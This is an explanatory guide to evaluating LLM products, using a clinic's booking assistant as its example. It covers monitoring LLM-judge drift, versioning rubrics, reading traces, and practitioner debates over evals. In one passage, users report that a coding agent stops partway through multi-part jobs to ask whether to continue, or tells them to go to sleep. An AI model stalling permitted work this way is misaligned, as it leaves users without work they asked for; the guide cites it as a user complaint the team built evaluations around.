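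The method has to tell a real change from ordinary variation, and it does this by betting. For each criterion, it places one bet that the judge has become harsher and another that it has become more lenient. Each bet starts with a stake of 1. After each regraded anchor, the method multiplies the stake on "harsher" by

1 + *λ*(*q* − *g*),

where *g* is the gap between the judge's score and the human grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *q* is the average gap when monitoring began. The method chooses *λ*, the size of the bet, using only earlier results. Suppose *q* is 0.5 and *λ* is 1. If the judge marks an anchor unusually harshly and *g* is 0.4, the stake grows by 10%. The bet on "more lenient" reverses the sign.

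If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, meaning they make no money on average. Someone who starts with £1 in a fair game and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching £100. With five criteria there are ten bets, so if the method raises an alarm when any stake reaches £100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts and however often the team looks.

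Ordinary significance tests don't offer that protection when a team repeats them. At the usual 5% level, 26 independent weekly tests would have a 74% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^26). In Li's simulations on chatbot answers, a test repeated after every regraded anchor raised false alarms in 75% of the runs where nothing changed.

Another set of bets tests for a fall in the live scores. If these bets trigger an alarm, the method waits for a set number of further outputs, such as 300. If the anchors also trigger an alarm by then, or already have, the method attributes the fall to the judge. Otherwise it attributes the fall to the product. When both have changed, the method is designed to point to the judge, because a changed judge makes the live scores unreliable. The team then has to recalibrate the judge before it can assess the product.

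Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 outputs, built from real chatbot answers and summaries that models had already scored. The change came at the 300th output. The table shows the results with 200 anchors.

| Simulated change | Correct result | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly more lenient model replaces the judge | Judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| The judge gets stricter instructions | Judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
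| The product gets worse on one topic | Product | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

The lenient judge was an easy case for attribution because it raised the scores, and the live monitor detects only drops. The stricter instructions were a better test, and in half of those runs the product also got worse.

The paper's proof limits how often the method attributes a change to the judge when only the product has changed. It does not limit the opposite mistake, attributing a change in the judge to the product, although the paper's conclusion states that the method does. With 50 anchors and one regraded every 20 outputs, the method made this second mistake in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers, because the live scores raised an alarm long before the anchors did. A team that grades many live outputs therefore needs to regrade anchors often too.

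The method can also be slow for a small product. In the chatbot streams, the anchors exposed the lenient judge after a median of 498 outputs and the strict one after 370. At 200 conversations a week, the clinic would wait about two weeks or more. It could instead rerun the judge on all 100 anchors every Monday and look at any verdicts that had changed.

More importantly, the method depends on the human grades on the anchors remaining correct. At the clinic, it would probably have shown no change, even though the judge was still passing late alerts that the manager now fails. Li recognizes this limit and advises relabeling the anchors periodically. The team must then recalculate the starting gap, or the new labels will look like a change in the judge.

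Li's live monitor also shows why the clinic should keep separate figures for different kinds of request. When the product got slightly worse on one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it. With the stronger judge grading 30% of outputs, a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it in about 70% of runs.

### Dating the rubric and regrading

The manager records the new rule, "An alert counts only if it comes at the patient's first request," as version 2 of the handover criterion, with the date and the reason for the change. From then on, the clinic stores the rubric version with every grade, along with who or what gave it. If the judge gave the grade, the clinic also stores the judge's model version and instructions. The March grades stay in the records under version 1, so anyone can see which standard was used for an old figure.

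The judge's 200 test conversations still carry grades from version 1. Regrading them takes the manager about two hours at 36 seconds each, and the training and development conversations take longer. The team then revises the judge's instructions and should measure its catch rate and false alarm rate again, even if the rewrite seems harmless. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that edits which passed standard validation still cut judges' accuracy by up to 27.9% on the kind of material the team cared about.

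If the dashboard switched to the new standard, the jump from 11% to 20% would look like a collapse in quality. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting one measure under a fixed standard and another under the current one. The clinic can keep running the old judge for the fixed measure, to see whether the assistant is improving, and use the revised judge for the current one, to see how far the assistant falls short of what the clinic now wants.

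### A routine for catching changes early

Anthropic suggests reading a sample of traces every week and sorting through user feedback constantly. The clinic can add checks on the judge and the standard, because each part of the routine misses something that another may catch.

| Practice | What it catches | What it costs the clinic | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 20 random conversations a week | Common new failures | 12 minutes a week | Most rare failures |
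| Read every conversation behind a complaint or a booking that staff had to correct | Serious or unexpected failures | Depends on the number | Problems that nobody reports or corrects |
| Rerun the judge on the anchors each week | Changes in the judge | 100 judge calls | Changes on kinds of request that the anchors lack |
| Regrade the anchors and grade 100 fresh conversations every six months | Changes in the standard and large changes in the product | Two hours each time | Small changes, and anything between gradings |
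| Have staff book their own check-ups through the public version | Faults that appear in ordinary use | A few minutes per booking | Requests that staff wouldn't think to make |
| Give a new version to a tenth of patients first | Faults that show up quickly | A slower release | Rare faults and small declines |

A weekly sample of 20 conversations has an 18% chance of including a failure that affects one conversation in 100. Over 13 weeks the chance rises to 93%, though the reader still has to recognize the failure. As in the error analysis, only the randomly chosen conversations should count towards failure rates.

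Some events call for an immediate review. A new model or prompt for the assistant can introduce new faults and change the judge's error rates, so the team replays its stored tests, reads about 30 new conversations and checks the judge against fresh grades. When a new group of patients arrives, perhaps because the clinic has started treating children, the team reads a sample of their conversations and starts a second anchor set that includes them. It keeps the original set unchanged for comparisons with March. A new policy, such as dropping an insurer, requires a new rubric version and new grades for the conversations it affects.

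A larger company can automate much of this. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes a set of replayable tests that the video-editing company Descript built from real users' projects. After a model change, the team gets results on quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours. It now also uses signs of user dissatisfaction to guide development. But replayed tests can't show how people will respond to the new version.

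Staff use and gradual release can fill some of that gap. Staff have to use exactly the version that patients get, because an internal version can hide a fault, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. Gradual release limits how many patients a bad version reaches, but a small clinic will learn little from the numbers. A tenth of its traffic is 20 conversations a week. If a new version doubled missed handovers from 10% to 20%, the clinic would expect four instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. So someone should read all 20, which takes 12 minutes, before the other patients get the new version.

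## How much evaluation a team needs, and how findings become fixes

The clinic now has a judge, an anchor set, a dated rubric and a weekly reading routine, all for 200 conversations a week. Some successful teams would call that excessive. They use their own product all day, fix whatever annoys them and release again, and they think a test suite would mostly slow them down.

### The dispute over coding agents

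This disagreement became a public argument in early September 2025, when the Ben's Bites newsletter *any model in your cli* collected posts from both sides. One widely shared claim was that Claude Code, which many programmers admired, did not use evals. In *Evals are the new PRD*, Aakash, who hosts a product-management podcast, recalls hearing from someone who had been championing evals at work and whose boss had brought up the claim.

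The argument for little formal evaluation is that a programmer who builds a coding agent and works in it all day sees far more outputs than any test set holds, can usually tell whether the code is good, and can change the product the same afternoon. A test set contains only the tasks somebody thought of, and it takes work to keep up to date. *Evals are a scam*, a post summarized in Ben's Bites, adds that a team shouldn't let outsiders who know nothing about its product decide what to measure, and that most evals companies sell logging and complexity. Raindrop, which sells tools for monitoring live products, argues that, increasingly, what happens after release shows how well an agent works.

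Anthropic's Cat Wu described working this way in an interview with Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. The team uses its own product every day. It gives new features first to Anthropic's staff and some early customers, and Wu wants their feedback to be brutal. The team releases a feature to the public only if enough people inside the company use it and keep using it, so every engineer knows what to aim for.

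Thorough tests can also be slow. An article from USENIX describes a team whose product generates apps. The team tests it on 30 requests, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a photography app can save an edited picture. If each of the 900 checks took a person one minute, testing one version would take 15 hours. A team with heavy traffic could get an answer sooner by releasing a change to a fraction of users. The app team keeps the full test for major decisions.

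Shreya Shankar replied to the sceptics in an essay, *In Defense of AI Evals, for Everyone*. According to a summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites, Shankar accepts that experts can manage without fixed metrics, but argues that an expert who regularly uses the product and improves it in response is doing evals. Ankur Goyal, who runs the evaluation company Braintrust, made the same argument to Aakash and called the claim about Claude Code factually incorrect, but admitted not knowing what process the team followed.

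This reply is right about what the word "evaluation" covers. But if trying out the product counts, then every team evaluates, and each team still has to decide whether to store test cases, write down criteria and run the tests before each release.

### What Claude Code's makers did

Anthropic's account of Claude Code's development partly supports both sides. The team began by iterating quickly on feedback from staff and outside users. It later added evaluations, first for narrow matters such as concise replies and file edits, then for harder ones such as over-engineering, where the agent builds more than the task needs. Anthropic doesn't say when it added them, so we can't tell from its account whether the September claim was true when people were repeating it.

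According to Anthropic, teams get surprisingly far by testing manually, using the product themselves and relying on intuition. Trouble usually starts once the product has grown and users report that it feels worse after a change, because the team can only guess whether the decline is real or noise. When a new model comes out, a team without evaluations may need weeks to try it out, while a team that has them can upgrade in days.

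By July 2026 the Claude Code team relied heavily on tests. Wu told Willison that the team runs its whole set of evaluations on each new model before switching to it. The team also ranks users' complaints and builds evaluations for them in that order. Users complain, for example, when the agent tells them to go to sleep, or stops after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue. Wu said "We don't have complete confidence" when asked whether the team could be sure that a change to the product's instructions was an improvement.

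A success story like this one can't show that starting informally was the best choice. Aakash mentions product leaders who relied on "vibes" to build features that helped their companies reach valuations of $500 million or more, but podcast hosts don't usually invite teams that worked the same way and failed. Daily use can also miss faults, even at Anthropic, where staff didn't at first reproduce the ones that customers reported in spring 2026.

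### When informal checks are enough

Goyal says Claude Code could start informally because the people building it were close to its users. At Anthropic, the people who train the model, build the product and use it work in the same company, so feedback travels fast. In a healthcare company, good engineers may have no idea what doctors need. Goyal, whose parents are both doctors, says they are almost impossible to follow when they talk about work. Braintrust has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells tools to companies whose engineers are far from their users, but the reasoning is sound regardless.

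Informal checks also work better when users can see errors for themselves, when errors do little harm, and when there is enough traffic to measure the effect of a change quickly.

| Condition | A coding agent built by programmers | The clinic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The builders resemble the users | Yes, they write code with it every day | No, staff already know the dentists and the calendar |
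| Users notice errors | Often, because broken code tends to fail | Sometimes, but a patient can't tell that staff never got an alert |
| Errors do little harm | Usually, since a programmer can undo an edit | Not when the assistant overlooks an emergency |
| There is enough traffic for A/B tests | Yes, for a popular agent | No |

No study has tested these four conditions against how products turned out, so they are a judgement, though the last one is easy to calculate. Suppose 10% of people who text an assistant also have to phone, and a new version would reduce that to 9%. An A/B test needs about 27,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. A hotel assistant with 5,000 conversations a day would collect that many in less than a week, but the clinic would need about two and a half years. Even if the new version halved the share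 to 5%, the clinic would need more than four weeks.

A team that makes a coding agent doesn't necessarily belong in the left-hand column. Replit's agent builds whole applications for people who describe what they want in ordinary language, and those people care about whether the finished app works. ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how Replit built its own benchmark to test this, which it uses alongside A/B tests and a system that groups traces to find patterns of failure.

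A team can use more than one method. Spotify has enough traffic for A/B tests but still uses evals. Its *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends running evals early and often to find the best candidates, then running an experiment to check that real users respond as predicted. Weaker evidence is enough for small changes. The clinic can apply the same idea by basing the evidence it needs on the harm a change could cause, rather than on traffic. It can change the assistant's greeting after reading a few replies, but it should replay every stored emergency before it changes the handover instruction.

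Estimates of the total effort differ widely. Husain and Shankar report that 60% to 80% of development time in their projects went on work such as error analysis. The Lenny's Podcast episode *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, an interview with the same two people, describes a method that takes 30 minutes a week after the initial setup. Both figures can be right, because the first covers building a product and includes much of what other engineers would call debugging, while the second covers maintaining a product that already works. A team that budgets only 30 minutes a week will underestimate the work needed in the first few months.

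### What 19 practitioners were doing

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people outside the famous companies, who worked on products ranging from clinical speech software to a creative writing assistant, in organizations from tiny start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. Almost all built on models from other companies. Seventeen collected user feedback, 15 worked with subject experts, 13 used automated tests, and 12 started with informal "vibe checks". Only three used LLM judges, and another participant had rejected them as a black box.

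Some of the informal checks were quite methodical. The designer of the writing assistant ran the same prompt for many fictional characters, scored each line out of ten for how much it sounded like the character when spoken aloud, and kept the scores in a large spreadsheet. A data scientist who worked on tools for law enforcement used informal prompting to learn what to look for, then generated a larger set of responses for users to rate.

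Van der Maden and colleagues argue that such informal checks are a necessary adaptation to language models, and that researchers should support them instead of waiting for better metrics. But several participants described their own methods as unscientific or not yet formalized, and 11 were trying to make their methods reusable. Informal checks may persist because they catch what metrics miss, or because teams are short of time and don't know what else to do. Interviews can't distinguish between these explanations because they rely on self-reports.

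The interviews took place between February and May 2025, so the count of three LLM judges is probably out of date. The researchers recruited through professional networks, which may have brought in people who already cared about evaluation and missed teams that had given up on it.

Newer figures are scarce. *In Defense of AI Evals, for Everyone* (Pan, 2025), a software engineer's post with the same title as Shankar's essay, cites a survey by LangChain, a company that sells evaluation tools. The post is dated 2025 but describes the survey as from 2026, so its text or date must have changed. In the survey, 52% of organizations tested on stored inputs before release, 37% evaluated live traffic, and 32% named quality as their main barrier to putting a product into use. Pan thinks the low rates of testing explain the quality problems, but the percentages don't show whether the organizations with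 quality problems were the ones that skipped evaluation. Teams that test may even be more likely to report poor quality, because they have looked for it.

The survey also seems to conflict with the impression of a blogger called Steve, who writes that serious AI products without evals have become uncommon. Both could be true if most of the organizations without tests have only prototypes, but neither source shows whether that is the case.

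### Why results don't turn into repairs

Seventeen of the 19 participants had gathered evaluation results but couldn't work out what to change, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap.

One reason is that feedback often describes a whole experience. A participant building a training chatbot showed it to a young Black woman, who found it patronizing. The team hadn't noticed this and took her comment seriously, but the cause could have been the tone set by the prompt, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation.

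Even a precise score may not show what caused a fault. Many products retrieve documents and pass them to the model. If an answer is wrong, the search may have found the wrong document, the prompt may have given the model the wrong instructions, or the model may have misread the document. One participant described faults caused by a combination of six components. The team had to develop a separate set of tests to find the cause. Another asked, "Which dials do I change?" A third gave the example of a score of 4.6 out of ten, which is no help unless somebody knows what produced it. The same is true of the clinic's 4.6 out of five, although that score looks better.

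In the most extreme case, a researcher at a company that makes case-management software asked what the team would do if groundedness (how well answers match the customer's documents) scored only 0.5. The developers didn't want to answer. The AI engineer offered only to monitor for trends, and no one would say whether a bad enough score would lead the company to withdraw the product. The choice of metric probably made this worse. The team had picked groundedness after a long argument in which designers, product managers and engineers turned out to be discussing different things, and they chose it because they objected to it least.

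Reading traces is a direct way to narrow this gap, as long as each trace records what the lookup returned. Suppose the clinic has connected its assistant to a list of accepted insurers, but patients still get wrong answers about cover. The team reads 20 of those conversations. In 13, the lookup returned the wrong plan or nothing, so the team repairs the lookup. In the other seven, the lookup returned the right entry but the assistant contradicted it. The team replays those seven several times with a clearer instruction, then with the old instruction and a stronger model, to see which change removes the error. A groundedness score would have missed the cases where the lookup returned the wrong plan, because the replies matched what it returned.

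### Three remedies

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning the evaluation along with the product. For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how it would detect that failure and what it could adjust. One participant used a fuller version called system-theoretic process analysis, in which a team lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, works out the hazards that lead to them and turns those hazards into requirements. Each test belongs to a requirement, so a failed test shows which requirement was not met. As with any evaluator written in advance, somebody has to foresee a failure before the team can test for it.

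They also recommend keeping a shared log of what the team observes, meeting for half an hour each week to update the criteria, and having experts explain why an output fails as well as marking it wrong. One participant's team reported saving weeks by keeping its evaluation materials, while others repeated the same discoveries on every project.

Their last recommendation is to change one thing at a time, measure the effect, and note the date, the result and whether the team kept the change. One participant described the alternative, which is to throw everything out and start again.

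Testing one change at a time can mislead when two changes depend on each other. Suppose the clinic's assistant gets 12 of 40 stored insurance questions wrong. A better lookup alone leaves 11 wrong, because the assistant rarely uses it. An instruction to use the lookup leaves 12 wrong, because the old lookup is bad. With both changes, only two are wrong. A team that reverted every change that made little or no difference alone would have discarded both. Changes can also do harm in combination. Anthropic says its instruction to keep Claude Code's messages short hurt coding quality when combined with other prompt changes. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since three changes have eight combinations and ten have 1,024. A reasonable compromise is to test each change alone, test changes together when they could plausibly interact, and always test the exact version that will be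 released.

The evidence for all three remedies is thin. Van der Maden and colleagues drew them from participants' accounts and related research, and didn't test them. They credit the practices to successful teams, yet the participants who supplied most of the examples also appear in the paper describing the gap. The one with the elaborate hazard analysis complained of known problems that nobody would pay to fix. Perhaps these participants learned the practices from bad experiences, or perhaps the practices aren't enough when nobody has the authority or budget to act.

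### One expert or several

Someone has to decide what counts as a failure. On Lenny's Podcast, Husain advises against giving open coding to a committee, because a committee is usually unnecessary and can make the work so expensive that the team stops doing it. Husain would appoint one person who knows the field and whose judgment the team trusts, often the product manager. At the clinic, that person is the practice manager. One grader is faster than several and applies a single standard to all the labels for the judge, even if that standard shifts over time.

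The drawback of relying on the manager as the only expert is that nobody catches the problems the manager misses. An LLM judge tuned to the manager's grades will miss the same problems in every conversation it grades.

To look for blind spots, the clinic's manager and a receptionist separately grade the same 50 conversations, which takes each of them only half an hour. Both pass 34 and both fail eight. The manager alone fails one, and the receptionist alone fails seven.

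The manager and the receptionist agree on 42 of the 50 conversations, or 84%, but two people who pass most conversations will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. The manager fails 18% of the conversations and the receptionist 30%, so if their grades were unrelated they would still agree on about 63% (0.18 × 0.30 + 0.82 × 0.70). Kappa divides their agreement above that level by the maximum possible above it, (0.84 − 0.63) ÷ (1 − 0.63), which gives about 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

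The seven conversations that the manager and receptionist disagreed on matter more than the number. In five of them, the assistant promised that someone would call back within ten minutes. The manager thought this was good service, but the receptionist knew that the front desk can't do it at lunchtime, when many patients text. The disagreement exposed a fault that the manager would have kept approving, and the clinic can fix it by changing the promise or the lunch rota. In the other two, the manager missed a wrong date, just as one of the coffee-ordering agent's two annotators missed real defects that the other found.

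Anthropic treats disagreement mainly as a defect in the test. It defines a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and says a task that fails this standard needs more work. That is right for a test that blocks releases, because an ambiguous rule adds noise to the score. But it would have been the wrong response to the woman who found the training chatbot patronizing. Everyone on the team might have thought its tone was fine, in which case a majority vote would have overruled her. Rewriting the rubric until she agreed would also have hidden the problem.

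Disagreement is therefore worth examining when the graders represent different groups of users or do different jobs, and when each can give a reason the others hadn't considered. It is more likely to be noise when neither grader can explain the verdict or when they change their minds on a second reading. Some of the remaining disagreements will be real conflicts. One interviewee who worked on legal research said the employer, the vendor, the users and the engineers each cared about something different. In such cases, one person has to decide, as with the intake chatbot's expressions of sympathy, or the product has to behave differently for different users.

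One person can set the rule while others grade a shared sample every few months. The person who sets the rule writes down the objections they overrule, so that if patients later make the same complaint, the team can see who predicted it.

### Signs of a weak process

A team can have plenty of evaluators and still learn nothing from them. Steve calls this "eval theatre" and describes a dashboard where a number has risen from 0.71 to 0.74, but nobody knows what it means or would have acted differently if it had fallen. The signs below are judgements based on cases like that one and on the interviews. No study has tested whether teams that show these signs build worse products.

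If nobody can name the person who reads the outputs, probably no one reads them regularly. When a team says that everyone looks at them, its members tend to assume a colleague has done it. Anthropic found that a set of evaluations needs a clear owner. It settled on dedicated teams for the infrastructure, while product teams and experts contribute most of the tasks. A small company needs only one named person and a deputy to cover holidays.

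It is also a bad sign if the reader can't describe a failure they recently found by reading. The product might have improved, or the samples might have missed the failures by chance. If the clinic's assistant fails in 10% of conversations, a weekly sample of 20 has a 12% chance of containing no failures, but four such weeks in a row would happen by chance only about once in 4,600 times. It is more likely that the reader is skimming or has got used to the faults.

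The next sign is a score that has never changed a decision. A team can write beside each metric what it would do if the number fell by a stated amount. If the answer is always to keep watching, it can drop the metric. But a check that has never failed may still be able to catch a problem. The clinic can find out by deleting the handover instruction from a test copy of the assistant and running the release tests. If they still pass, they don't catch a missing handover instruction.

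Finally, the people who review the product may have no power to delay it. A practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues said that when findings arrive late, everyone decides to launch and deal with the problem afterwards, and then nobody does. OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o even though some of its testers had voiced doubts. Claude Code has a stricter rule for its standing instructions, an important part of the product. The team told Willison that a designated owner must approve every change to them.

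A veto can also be misused, since a reviewer who is blamed for bad launches but not for slow ones has an incentive to block releases. The clinic could let the dentist who reads the emergency conversations postpone any release by a week, provided the dentist gives a written reason and cites at least one conversation as evidence. The manager could overrule the dentist, but would also have to do so in writing.
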